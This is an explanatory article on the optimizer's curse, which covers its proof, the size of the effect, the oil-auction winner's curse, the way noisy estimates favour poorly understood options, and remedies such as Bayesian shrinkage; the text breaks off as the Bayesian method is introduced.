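# The Optimizer's Curse: Why the Best-Looking Option Tends to Be Overestimated

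## What the optimizer's curse is and where it came from

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in decision-making: when someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that option tends to deliver less than estimated. This happens even when each estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, so choosing the highest estimate makes it more likely that the chosen option was overestimated.

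James Smith and Robert Winkler, both then at Duke University, named the effect. They worked in decision analysis, which breaks a choice into options, probabilities and payoffs and computes what each option is worth on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) opens with an executive hearing a team of analysts recommend an investment. The work looks careful and she sees no bias in it, but she doubts the estimated value. Her doubt may be reasonable even if the analysts' method was sound, because they recommended the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler suggest that the curse may be one reason decision makers grow sceptical of the analyses they commission.

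### Definitions and proof

An option's true value is what it would actually deliver, which nobody knows at the time of choosing. Smith and Winkler think of it as the figure analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. For example, a firm might pay $50,000 for a study of an option whose true value would cost millions to work out. The estimate is the value the cheaper study assigns to the option, and it equals the true value plus an estimation error. An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero for a given option before any selection, meaning that if the firm repeated the study many times with fresh data, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out. Disappointment is the estimate of the chosen option minus its true value.

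The optimizer's curse is the fact that expected disappointment is positive when people choose the option with the highest unbiased estimate. This disappointment is separate from bad luck. A true value is already an average over chance events, so a well with a true value of $20 million may still come up dry. Good and bad luck of this kind cancel out over many decisions, but the error that comes from picking the highest estimate does not.

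Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of the curse for true values that are fixed but unknown. The best option is the one with the highest true value, and the chosen option is the one with the highest estimate. The two may differ.

1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because it is the highest of all.
2. The best option's estimate averages out at the best option's true value, because the estimate is unbiased.
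3. No option, the chosen one included, has a true value above that of the best option.

Writing V for an estimate, μ for a true value and E for an average over the possible errors, the three steps join into one line:

E[V(chosen)] ≥ E[V(best)] = μ(best) ≥ E[μ(chosen)]

The average estimate of the chosen option is therefore at least as high as its average true value. The two are equal only if estimation errors never make an inferior option look best.

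The second step is the most important. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error in that option's estimate averages zero. But an option is chosen partly because of its error, so the chosen option's error can't be assumed to average zero. The proof requires only that each estimate be unbiased. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, be independent of one another or be equal in size (when they are unequal, the options with the largest errors gain most from the selection).

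### How large the disappointment is

The proof establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reprints, three options all have a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, and their errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one, which means that about two thirds of errors are smaller than one in either direction. Each estimate has an even chance of being above zero, and the highest is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85. Since the chosen option's true value is zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

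The example scales to any units. If three projects are equally valuable and the estimates of their value typically miss by $10 million, the project with the highest estimate will look about $8.5 million better than it is, on average.

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. Let F(v) be the probability that a single estimate falls below some value v. The highest of n independent estimates falls below v only if all n do, which has probability F(v)^n. This formula gives the whole distribution of the highest estimate, and the average of that distribution is the expected disappointment when the true values are all zero. Smith and Winkler report the results for up to ten options, and the later columns follow from the same formula.

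| Number of equally good options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The value for 30 options agrees with the rule of thumb of about twice the standard deviation given in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which also appears in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The growth slows quickly, and going from 10 options to 1,000 only slightly more than doubles the disappointment. Even a choice between two equally good options inflates the winner's estimate by more than half a standard deviation.

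Smith and Winkler point out that equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate the options. In practice, some options are better than others, and the further apart their true values are, the less often an error changes the ranking. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options with evenly spaced true values (−1, 0 and +1, for example), again with errors of standard deviation one. The figures they printed in 2006 were wrong and badly understated the effect. After a reader, Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants, alerted them, they replaced the whole column in a 2007 correction.

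| Distance between neighbouring true values | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a distance of 1.0, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and should still expect a disappointment of 0.54, nearly two thirds of the worst case. This disappointment can be split into two parts, as in the proof. Roughly 0.22 arises because the winning estimate averages about 1.22, while the best option is worth only 1. The other 0.32 or so arises because the analyst picks the middle or the worst option more than a quarter of the time, which lowers the chosen option's average true value to about 0.68.

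That first part, 0.22, equals the figure Smith and Winkler first printed, and the first parts at distances of 0.4 and 2.0 also match their original figures. In their correction, they mention an error in the simulation but don't describe it. The simulation probably compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, when it should have used the true value of the option chosen.

### Errors that all the options share

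The examples so far assume that the error in each estimate is independent of the others, which is often false. Smith and Winkler mention a company comparing several ways to develop an oil field. Its estimates may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground, and if that guess is too high, all the plans look too good.

Their illustration uses two equally valuable options. The analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a fixed amount, say $1 million, and picks the one with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely combinations. In three of them, at least one estimate is too high, and the winner is overestimated by $1 million. In the fourth, both are too low, and the winner is underestimated by $1 million. The average disappointment is $500,000. If the two errors always match, both estimates are too high half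 the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. The worst case is when the errors are always opposite, because the analyst always picks the overestimated option and is disappointed by $1 million every time.

A shared error moves every estimate by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking. Only the part of each error specific to that option can affect which one is chosen. If the options are equally good and their errors are normal, with equal standard deviations and the same positive correlation ρ between every pair, the expected overestimate is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

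The shared error can still be large in any single decision. The company that overestimates its oil will be disappointed whichever plan it adopts. The shared error averages zero only over many decisions, with some errors high and others low.

### Regression to the mean

The optimizer's curse resembles regression to the mean. Students with the highest marks on one exam tend to score closer to the class average on the next, because their first result was partly luck. Both effects come from noisy measurement, and a second, independent study of a chosen project would also tend to give a lower estimate than the first.

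The optimizer's curse is still different from regression to the mean. Regression to the mean applies at both ends of the scale and requires no decision. The lowest scorers on an exam tend to do better the next time, whether or not anybody acts on their marks. The optimizer's curse concerns the estimate for an option that somebody picked because its estimate was high, and that estimate tends to be too high. The number of candidates also matters differently. The fraction of their distance from the average by which scores regress depends on how reliable the exam is, and adding more students of the same kind doesn't change it. Adding more options does increase the expected disappointment, because the highest estimate on a longer list is typically more extreme.

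### The oil-lease auctions

Oil companies encountered a version of the problem decades before it got its current name. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of Atlantic Richfield (Arco) published *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, a paper on auctions for drilling rights. *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geology magazine AAPG Explorer, describes it as the seminal paper on the problem. The three men had first tried a probability model of bidding in 1962. They warned that a company often gets to buy a property because someone else has looked at it and turned it down.

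In *The Winner's Curse* (1988), a survey of the evidence, the economist Richard Thaler repeats the three men's finding that, excluding the years before 1950, the Gulf of Mexico had paid oil companies less than a local credit union would have. They reasoned that even if companies' estimates of a tract's value are right on average, some are too high and some too low, and the companies with the highest estimates tend to bid the most. A company therefore tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) turned this hypothesis into a formal model and found that it held well beyond oil and gas sales. The effect became known as the winner's curse.

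The gaps between bids were wide enough to allow for large errors. Thaler reports that in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 26% of the tracts, the winner bid at least four times as much as the runner-up. Later work on 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases sold between 1954 and 1969 found that 62% were dry and that the average lease lost $192,128 in present value at a 12.5% discount rate.

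It is harder to say whether this shows companies making a systematic mistake. A second team studied the same sales, using a 5% discount rate and other changes of method, and concluded that the firms had made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 largest bidders would have earned more by bidding less, and the median firm should have offered about 68% of what it did. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, consider such field data too ambiguous to settle the matter, since firms may have corrected properly for the curse but misjudged how many rivals would bid. Some economists were also suspicious because an oil company that warns its competitors about overbidding stands to gain if they listen.

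Laboratory auctions removed most of these doubts, at least for beginners. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran the first experiment with business students in Boston, who bid in groups on jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. A few extremely high bids contributed to that result, so Kagel and Levin and their colleagues ran repeated auctions in which bidders got feedback after every round and went bankrupt if they ran out of money. Inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 per auction in the first nine rounds, where the theory of rational bidding predicted a profit of $1.90. Eighty-two percent of the winning bids were too high for the winner to expect to break even.

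### How the auction case differs

In Kagel and Levin's auction experiments, each bidder received a private signal drawn evenly from a range extending ε above and below the item's true value. With n bidders, the highest signal exceeds the true value by an average of ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 60% of ε with four bidders and 75% with seven. An analyst who compared n equally valuable options, with errors drawn the same way, would overestimate the winner by the same amount on average.

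In an auction, however, several rivals each have their own estimate of one item's value, and the bidding selects the highest bidder. He has seen only his own estimate, so he has to work out what winning implies about everyone else's. According to the 1971 article, a bidder who has beaten 50 competitors should feel "ill." In the optimizer's curse, a single decision maker sees the estimates for all her options and selects one herself.

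An auction also involves strategy and a price. Kagel and Levin calculate that a rational bidder in their experiments should usually bid about ε below his signal. With four bidders, 60% of that reduction prevents an expected loss. The other 40% is meant to earn a profit, and how large it should be depends on how rivals bid. The executive choosing between investments has no rival bidders, and the price she pays for a project need not rise with her estimate of its value.

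Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. In the severe form, the winner pays more than the item is worth. In the milder form, the item is worth less than the winner estimated, but he may still make a profit, though a smaller one than he expected. The optimizer's curse corresponds to the milder form. Many recent papers use "winner's curse" for both the auction problem and the one-decision-maker problem, so readers need to check whether a paper is describing competing bidders or a single decision-maker.

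### From capital budgets to decision trees

Soon after the oil paper, a 1974 note by Keith Brown in the *Journal of Finance* moved from rival bidders to a single decision maker. The two-page note dealt with investment projects within a firm. As Thaler summarises it, if a firm considers many projects and funds only a few, the revenues of the funded ones will tend to fall short of their projections, even when the projections are unbiased across the full set. The firm is selecting among its own estimates, with no auction or competitor involved.

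Richard Harrison and James March generalised the point in 1984. They used the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between what a decision maker expected from a choice and what she got, and showed that the surprise tends to be unpleasant when a decision involves great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better the person it hires, but the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

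These predecessors had already described the effect, and Smith and Winkler credit them. They borrowed the idea of postdecision surprise from Harrison and March and modelled the name "optimizer's curse" on the winner's curse. They added an analysis written for professional decision analysts, who they thought had not understood or appreciated the problem. They measured how large the disappointment could be and proposed a Bayesian correction that combines each option's estimated value with prior expectations about that value.

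A second group, led by Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, independently reached much the same conclusion. He published *Evaluation of Multilevel Decision Trees* with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007. A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. In their version, chance first determines which of many situations the decision maker is in, and she then chooses between two actions whose payoffs she has only estimated. If she takes the better-looking action in each situation and averages the winning estimates to value the whole tree, the result will be too high. Adding more situations does not correct this, because the winning estimates are too high on average in every situation, and averaging cancels only errors in opposite directions. If the two actions are always equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the tree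 is overvalued by 0.56 standard deviations however many situations it includes.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, counts three citations of his own paper in almost twenty years, which he blames partly on its title. He readily concedes that Smith and Winkler made the better case for the problem's importance. He also notes that his paper deals with a large number of two-way choices, while theirs deals with a single choice among many options, some of which are much harder to estimate than others.

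## Why poorly understood options are overrepresented among the apparent best

When some options are much harder to estimate than others, the curse also affects which kind of option looks best. Suppose two investments are each truly worth $10 million. Analysts know the first well, and their estimates of it have a standard deviation of $1 million. They know little about the second, and their estimates of it have a standard deviation of $5 million. Both sets of estimates are unbiased, with normal errors. An estimate of the first will almost never be above $15 million, but an estimate of the second will be above $15 million about one time in six and below $5 million equally often.

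The estimate for a poorly understood option can have a large error, so it is more likely to be extremely high. It is equally likely to be extremely low, and in an average the two would cancel out. In a ranking, however, only the top estimate counts, and an option that falls far short of first place is no worse off than one that narrowly misses it. The low estimates therefore don't offset the extra chances of an extremely high one.

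Poorly understood options have this advantage only when the cutoff is high. If the firm approved every investment with an estimate above $5 million, the poorly understood one would miss the cutoff one time in six, while the familiar one would almost always pass. But to rank first among many candidates, an option usually needs an estimate well above what a typical candidate is worth.

### Ten actions, five of them bad

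The effect can be strong enough to make bad options look better than good ones. Suppose someone has to choose among ten actions. Five are truly worth $10 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, but their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. All the errors are normally distributed and independent, with a mean of zero. The chance that one of the bad five has the highest estimate can be calculated in three steps.

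1. The highest of five estimates with the same true value exceeds that value by 1.16 standard deviations on average. The best-looking good action therefore scores about 10 + 1.16 × 2 = $12.30.
2. A bad action beats this score only if its error exceeds $32.30, or 0.323 standard deviations. A normal error falls short of that 62.7% of the time.
3. A good action wins only if all five bad ones fall short, which has a probability of 0.627^5, or just under 10%.

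Each bad action has only a 37% chance of outscoring every good one, but there are five of them, so a bad action gets the top score about 90% of the time. The highest score among the good actions varies a little around $12.30, but too little to affect this result.

The action with the highest estimate is estimated at about $99 on average, but its true value averages about minus $17. Picking one of the ten actions at random would lose only $5 on average, so in this case choosing by rank is worse than choosing at random. The bad actions would have to lose about $100 each for the ranking to pick a good action even half the time.

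The result also depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the five bad estimates rest on a single doubtful assumption and are therefore all wrong by the same amount. They then have one chance of a large overestimate instead of five, though that one error can lift all of them above the good ones. A bad action wins 37% of the time instead of 90%, which is still a lot for actions that lose money.

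### A simulation with charities

The ten actions are an extreme case, because the poorly understood ones are also the worst. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a February 2026 post by the blogger titotal, simulates a milder case in which the poorly understood options are as good on average as the others. An imaginary charity evaluator compares 30 interventions by the number of lives each would save per million dollars. The true effects are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives.

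In the first version, every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 50 lives. Over ten thousand runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the top-ranked intervention by about 50 lives, or roughly 25% of its actual value. The top-ranked intervention was still the best one in slightly more than half of the runs, and in the rest it was usually among the best three.

In the second version, 15 of the 30 interventions are "speculative". Their true effects follow the same distribution as before, but their errors have a standard deviation of 200 lives, four times that of the 15 "grounded" ones. The evaluator who took the highest estimate now chose a speculative intervention 93% of the time. About 70% of the time the evaluator made the wrong choice between the top speculative and the top grounded intervention. Ignoring the speculative half of the list and funding the top grounded intervention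 saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the overall winner. (When titotal discounted each estimate according to its reliability, grounded interventions won 90% of the time.)

The gap arises because the speculative estimates are more spread out. Estimates vary because both true values and errors vary, and when the two are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. The standard deviation is therefore √(100² + 50²), or about 112 lives, for the grounded estimates and √(100² + 200²), or about 224, for the speculative ones. The highest of 15 normal draws averages 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the top grounded estimate averages about 194 lives and the top speculative estimate about 388.

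True differences account for 80% of the variance in the grounded estimates but only 20% in the speculative ones. With normal distributions centred on zero, an intervention's true value is, on average, that same percentage of its estimate. The top grounded intervention therefore saves about 155 lives on average and the top speculative one about 78, even though the speculative estimate is twice as high.

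The chosen intervention still saves 78 lives, whereas one picked at random would save none on average. The noisy estimates therefore carry some information, and unlike the person with the ten actions, the evaluator in titotal's simulation does better by following the ranking than by choosing at random. The loss comes from passing over a grounded intervention that the evaluator had much better information about.

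### How the imbalance grows with the bar

The same two standard deviations show how likely each type of intervention is to score above a given threshold. A score of 300 lives is 2.68 standard deviations above the mean for a grounded intervention, but only 1.34 for a speculative one. In a normal distribution, 0.36% of cases lie above the first point and 9.0% above the second, so a speculative intervention is about 25 times as likely to score above 300.

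| Estimated lives saved | Chance that a grounded intervention scores higher | Chance that a speculative intervention scores higher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6% | 32.7% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 3.7% | 18.6% | 5 |
| 300 | 0.36% | 9.0% | 25 |
| 400 | 0.017% | 3.7% | 210 |
| 500 | 0.0004% | 1.3% | 3,300 |

The ratio grows faster and faster because the tail of a normal distribution thins out roughly with the square of the distance. If s is the smaller standard deviation, S the larger one and b a high bar, the ratio is approximately

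(S/s) × exp[(b²/2) × (1/s² − 1/S²)]

The bar enters as b², inside an exponential. Raising it from 300 to 400 therefore multiplies the ratio by more than eight.

Poorly understood options can dominate the top of a list even when they are rare overall. If only one intervention in a hundred were speculative, about two thirds of those scoring above 400 would still be speculative. A stricter cut-off raises that share further, even though an evaluator might set one to keep weak candidates out.

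Among interventions scoring above 300, the grounded ones would save an average of about 267 lives and the speculative ones about 81, even though both types started from the same distribution of true effects.

### When nobody can tell which scores are reliable

The imaginary evaluator could see which interventions were speculative, but often that isn't possible. An extremely high score then suggests both that the option is good and that its score is unreliable. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argued that the second inference can outweigh the first, so that above some level a higher score indicates a lower expected true value.

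Denrell and Liu studied the performance of people and firms, where luck plays the same role as estimation error. In many fields, an early success makes the next one more likely, for example because it brings in money or attention. In their model, performance depends on skill and on the strength of this reinforcement, and agents differ much less in skill than in reinforcement. Where reinforcement is strong, a little early luck can grow into an exceptional record that small differences in skill could hardly produce. The very top performers therefore tend to be those with the strongest reinforcement, and expected skill is highest slightly below them, among the second best.

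Pop charts show a similar pattern. Among 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008, those that reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45, on average.

An experiment gives more convincing evidence than chart positions, which don't measure skill directly. In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) used data from the Music Lab experiment on song downloads to compare songs that ended with the same market share. Those that started out unpopular were of higher quality than those that started out popular, because the early favourites owed part of their final share to their head start. The researchers found a similar pattern in professional hockey, where Canadian players who reached the National Hockey League without having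 been picked for the junior league scored more points than those who had been picked. But the hockey data didn't come from an experiment, so other differences between the two groups, such as motivation, could be responsible.

The reversal can also occur without snowballing success. It appears in titotal's set-up if the labels are removed, so that the evaluator knows half the interventions are speculative but not which ones. The expected true value is 80% of the score for a grounded intervention and 20% for a speculative one. Without labels, the expected true value at each score is the average of these two values, weighted by the chance that an intervention with that score belongs to each type.

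| Score | Chance that the intervention is speculative | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 56 |
| 200 | 62% | 85 |
| 225 | 70% | 86 |
| 300 | 88% | 81 |
| 350 | 95% | 80 |
| 400 | 98% | 84 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 100 |

Between scores of about 225 and 340, the expected true value falls as the score rises. An intervention that scores 300 is much more likely to be speculative than one that scores 225, so it should save about five fewer lives. Above about 340, almost every intervention is speculative, so a higher score barely increases that likelihood and the expected value rises again.

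The decline in this example is small and depends on two conditions. First, the types must differ greatly in reliability. If the speculative errors had a standard deviation of 100 lives instead of 200, the expected true value would always rise with the score, though more slowly at high scores. Second, the evaluator must be unable to tell the types apart. Among options known to be of the same type, a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

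The recovery at very high scores depends on the errors being normally distributed. When luck is heavy-tailed, an extreme performance reveals little about skill, as *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) points out.

### Why unfamiliar options tend to have wide errors

Estimates of unfamiliar options tend to have wider errors because of how people make estimates, not because the mathematics requires it. The simplest reason is a lack of data. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a trial with 100 participants gives an error twice as wide as a similar trial with 400. Established options have usually been through more trials, and people who have run a programme for years have had time to notice where the early estimates were wrong.

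Analysts extrapolate when they lack direct evidence. In charity evaluation, for example, the case that mass treatment for intestinal worms raises incomes rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment, according to titotal. The people in that study also had far heavier infections than people in some of the places where deworming charities now work. An estimate for those places therefore contains both the original study's sampling error and any error from applying its results to lighter infections.

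Speculative estimates also tend to combine more assumptions. A forecast that multiplies four independent guesses, each typically off by 20%, will typically be off by about 40%, compared with 20% for a forecast that needs only one such guess. All four guesses may be untested, and an analyst can't tell from the final number whether one of them is wrong.

titotal notes that bad guesses, mistaken assumptions and arithmetic slips have the same effect as random variation in data, and expects causes without experimental evidence to suffer more from the curse. Replacing the calculation with a gut feeling doesn't avoid the problem, because the options still get ranked and a gut feeling can also be badly wrong.

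A poor estimate may be biased as well as noisy. If enthusiasts write most of the estimates for new ideas, those estimates will be too high before anyone ranks them. This bias would add to the overestimation caused by the optimizer's curse.

### When the advantage disappears

Poorly understood options have no advantage when all estimates have errors of the same typical size. In the first version of titotal's simulation, every error had a standard deviation of 50, so no group of interventions was more likely than another to get a lucky overestimate. The intervention with the highest estimate was still worth less than estimated, on average.

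The advantage also disappears if the true values of the poorly understood options vary more, in proportion to their larger errors. Suppose the true effects of the speculative interventions had a standard deviation of 400 lives instead of 100, while their errors stayed at 200. The ratio of error to true spread would then be one half, as it is for the grounded interventions, and on average 80% of any score in either group would be real. Speculative interventions would fill even more of the top of the list than before, but their high ranking would be justified. An evaluator who saw only that speculative interventions kept winning could not tell this case from the original one, in which most of a winning score was error.

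Whether a ranking favours unfamiliar options too much depends on how much those options really differ from one another. There is reason to think some differ a lot. A new line of research may come to nothing or change a whole field, while two established programmes that distribute the same medicine probably do about equally well. In such a case, a wide margin of error alone is no reason to prefer the familiar option.

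The groups' average true effects also matter. titotal assumed they were equal and warns that other assumptions would change the results. For example, someone can be extremely certain that buying himself an Xbox will save no lives, but malaria vaccines are still a better use of the money.

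## The view that the top-ranked option is still the best choice

The option with the highest estimate can still be the best choice even if that estimate is too high. On this view, people who pick it are choosing correctly and only need to lower their expectations. In his 2026 post on decision trees, Gelman argues that the optimizer's decisions are sound and that the "curse" lies in a naive estimate of how well they will turn out.

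The view looks strongest when the alternative is not to optimize at all. In the first version of titotal's charity simulation, where all the estimates are equally reliable, the top estimate averages about 228 lives saved per million dollars, and the chosen intervention saves about 183, which is 45 fewer than estimated. Choosing at random would save none on average. Someone who knew every true effect would save about 204, so choosing the top estimate achieves nearly nine tenths of the best possible average.

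Choosing a project also requires only a ranking. If the analysts told the executive which project looked best without giving her any figures, she would have no forecast to be disappointed by, but she would still fund the same project and earn the same return.

### Why the order survives

The argument holds exactly under two conditions. All options must share one prior (the distribution of true values assumed before anyone evaluates an option), and all estimates must have errors of the same typical size. If the true values and the errors are also normally distributed, an option with estimate V has an expected true value of

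m + w(V − m)

Here m is the mean of the prior and w is the shrinkage factor, the weight given to the estimate. Both are the same for every option, so the formula narrows the gaps between options without changing their order. With m = 0 and w = 0.8, estimates of 30, 20 and 10 become 24, 16 and 8.

The decision maker can rank the options without knowing m or w, because any positive w gives the same order. She needs them only for the forecast. The prior doesn't have to be normal either. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2023) studies how to select the best members of a large group, such as teachers or hospitals, from noisy measurements. It proves that if the errors are normal with equal variance, ranking by expected true value gives the same order as ranking by the probability of belonging to the true top group. Both rise with the raw measurement, whatever the distribution of true values.

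As Gu and Koenker recount, Bahadur showed in 1950, without assuming a prior, that if errors are normal with the same variance, putting everything on the option with the highest sample average is the best rule that treats all options alike, whatever their true values. If only the average return matters, even a small, statistically insignificant lead is therefore a reason to pick the leader. Spreading the money over several options because their differences aren't statistically significant never does better and sometimes does worse.

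The best available choice may still be wrong much of the time. Gu and Koenker considered someone who tries to select the top tenth of a large group when the measurement errors have the same variance as the true values. About 53% of those selected don't belong to the true top tenth, even if the selector knows both distributions exactly. If the variance of the true values is five times that of the errors, the share drops to about 30%. Lowering these shares further requires better measurements, since reordering the same ones can't do it.

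### Overestimated value and lost value

Whether the curse harms anyone depends on how harm is measured. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied experiments in which a company shows different versions of, say, a web page to randomly chosen people and then adopts the best performer. They found that three different quantities are used to measure the "winner's curse".

- The *selective winner's curse* is the estimate of the chosen option minus its own true value, which is the same as disappointment.
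- The *global winner's curse* is the estimate of the chosen option minus the true value of the best option.
- *Regret* is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one.

The selective curse minus the global curse therefore equals regret. In the charity example, the top estimate is 228 lives, the chosen intervention saves 183, and the best one would have saved 204. The selective curse is therefore 45 lives, the global curse 24, and the regret 21. Only the 21 lives are a real loss, because no intervention on the list could have saved the other 24.

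In Ben-Haim's lecture notes, positive "regret" means an overestimate, which Berman and colleagues call the selective winner's curse. They use positive regret to mean an inferior choice.

Disappointment and regret can also move in opposite directions. For two options whose true values differ by Δ, Berman and colleagues give the expected regret as Δ × Φ(−Δ/s), where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates and Φ(−Δ/s) is the probability that errors reverse the options' order. Under the same assumptions, the expected disappointment is s × φ(Δ/s), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table shows both quantities for independent estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of one.

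| Difference in true value | Chance of choosing the better option | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (equally good) | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, so no choice is worse than another. Regret is greatest when the options differ by about as much as a typical estimation error. With smaller differences, mistakes are common but minor, and with larger ones, serious mistakes are possible but rare. A firm whose projects regularly fall short of their forecasts therefore can't conclude from this alone that it has been choosing badly.

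### Corrections that don't improve the choice

Many corrections change only the forecast. In a bootstrap correction, for example, the analyst draws many new samples from the experiment's own data, measures how much selection inflates the winner's estimate in those samples, and subtracts that amount from the original estimate. The winner has already been chosen by then, so regret stays the same. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) criticizes existing corrections for this reason, arguing that they can't help anyone find a better policy if the chosen one is ineffective.

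Other corrections make the choice worse. In sample splitting, the analyst picks the winner with one half of the data and estimates its value with the other half. This removes the overestimate, but the choice rests on half as much evidence. Suppose 50 people see each of two versions, and the better version is ahead by 0.2 standard deviations of individual outcomes. According to the formulas above, an analyst who uses all the data picks the worse version 16% of the time, loses 0.032 on average and overestimates the winner by 0.048. An analyst who splits the sample does not overestimate the winner on average, but picks the worse version 24% of the time and loses 0.048 on average, which is 50% more.

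Berman and colleagues also ran simulations based on data from Optimizely, a commercial platform for such experiments. They assumed that 82% of the versions had no effect and divided 5,700 visitors equally among two to ten versions. Picking the highest raw average gave the lowest regret for every number of versions. This supports choosing the top-ranked option, but only under favourable conditions, because the equal split gave the estimates errors of about the same size.

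### Where the view fails

If the errors differ in size, so does w, and an option with a lower estimate can have a higher expected true value. Different ranking methods also no longer give the same order. In one of Gu and Koenker's examples, the aim is to find the top 5% of a group with very unequal errors while keeping wrong picks to 10%. Ranking members by the probability that their true value is above zero finds 39% of the top group, while ranking them by the probability of belonging to the top 5% finds 69%. The first method ranks members that are almost certainly slightly good above members that may be excellent but have noisier measurements, so simply preferring reliable options can also be a mistake.

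Comparing an uncertain option with one whose value is known is an extreme case of unequal errors. Suppose one option has an estimate of 30, with w = 0.8 and a prior mean of zero, and another is certain to deliver 25. The first is worth 24 on average, so the second is the better choice even though it ranks lower. The raw ranking puts the worse option first whenever the uncertain option's estimate is between 25 and 31.25.

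The same problem can affect the decision to act at all. Suppose a company could replace its web page with the winner of an experiment. The estimated gain is $110,000 a year, but the new page costs $100,000 a year more to run. If w is 0.8 and the prior mean is zero, the expected gain is only $88,000, so the company should keep the old page. If the new page cost no more to run, the company should switch, because shrinking a positive estimate toward zero never makes it negative.

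A correction can also lead to the opposite mistake of keeping the old page when switching would have been better. Berman and colleagues warn that removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. A manager who wants clear evidence that the new page is better may then not get it.

Sometimes the choice is right but a plan based on the forecast is wrong. Titotal's evaluator picked the right intervention, but if she wanted to save 10,000 lives and relied on the estimate of 228 lives per million dollars, she would budget about $44 million. At the true average of 183, that money would save only about 8,000 people, and she would need about $55 million to reach her target.

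An overvalued decision tree of the kind Gelman describes can also lead to a bad plan. An oil company that used one to decide how much to pay for a drilling licence could overpay, even if it made the best available choice in every situation afterwards.

All these cases assume that the estimates are unbiased before selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a misspecified model (one whose form cannot represent the truth) breaks this assumption. The model is fitted to data from a randomized experiment and predicts well overall, but badly where observations are sparse. The treatment with the highest prediction lies in that sparse region and has no benefit. Yet if the best treatment lies in the upper half of the possible range, the forecast for the chosen treatment is at least three quarters of the best treatment's true benefit.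 The example is simplified, but ordinary linear regression with many variables can make similar errors where data are sparse. Lowering the forecast to zero would make it accurate, but the decision maker would still have chosen a treatment that doesn't work.

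## The view that Bayesian shrinkage removes the curse

Smith and Winkler thought decision makers could avoid the disappointment altogether. They proposed treating the result of an analysis as a noisy measurement and combining it with what the decision maker expected beforehand. In their abstract, they call this "disciplined skepticism". An executive who doubts her analysts' figure is right to lower it, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, determines by how much. The method has four steps.

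1. Before seeing any estimates, she sets a prior for the options' true values.
2. She judges how far the estimates typically fall from the true values.
3. Once the estimates arrive, she uses Bayes' rule to work out the average true value of each option given all of them. This average is called the posterior mean.
4. She picks the option with the highest posterior mean and uses that figure, not the original estimate, as her forecast.

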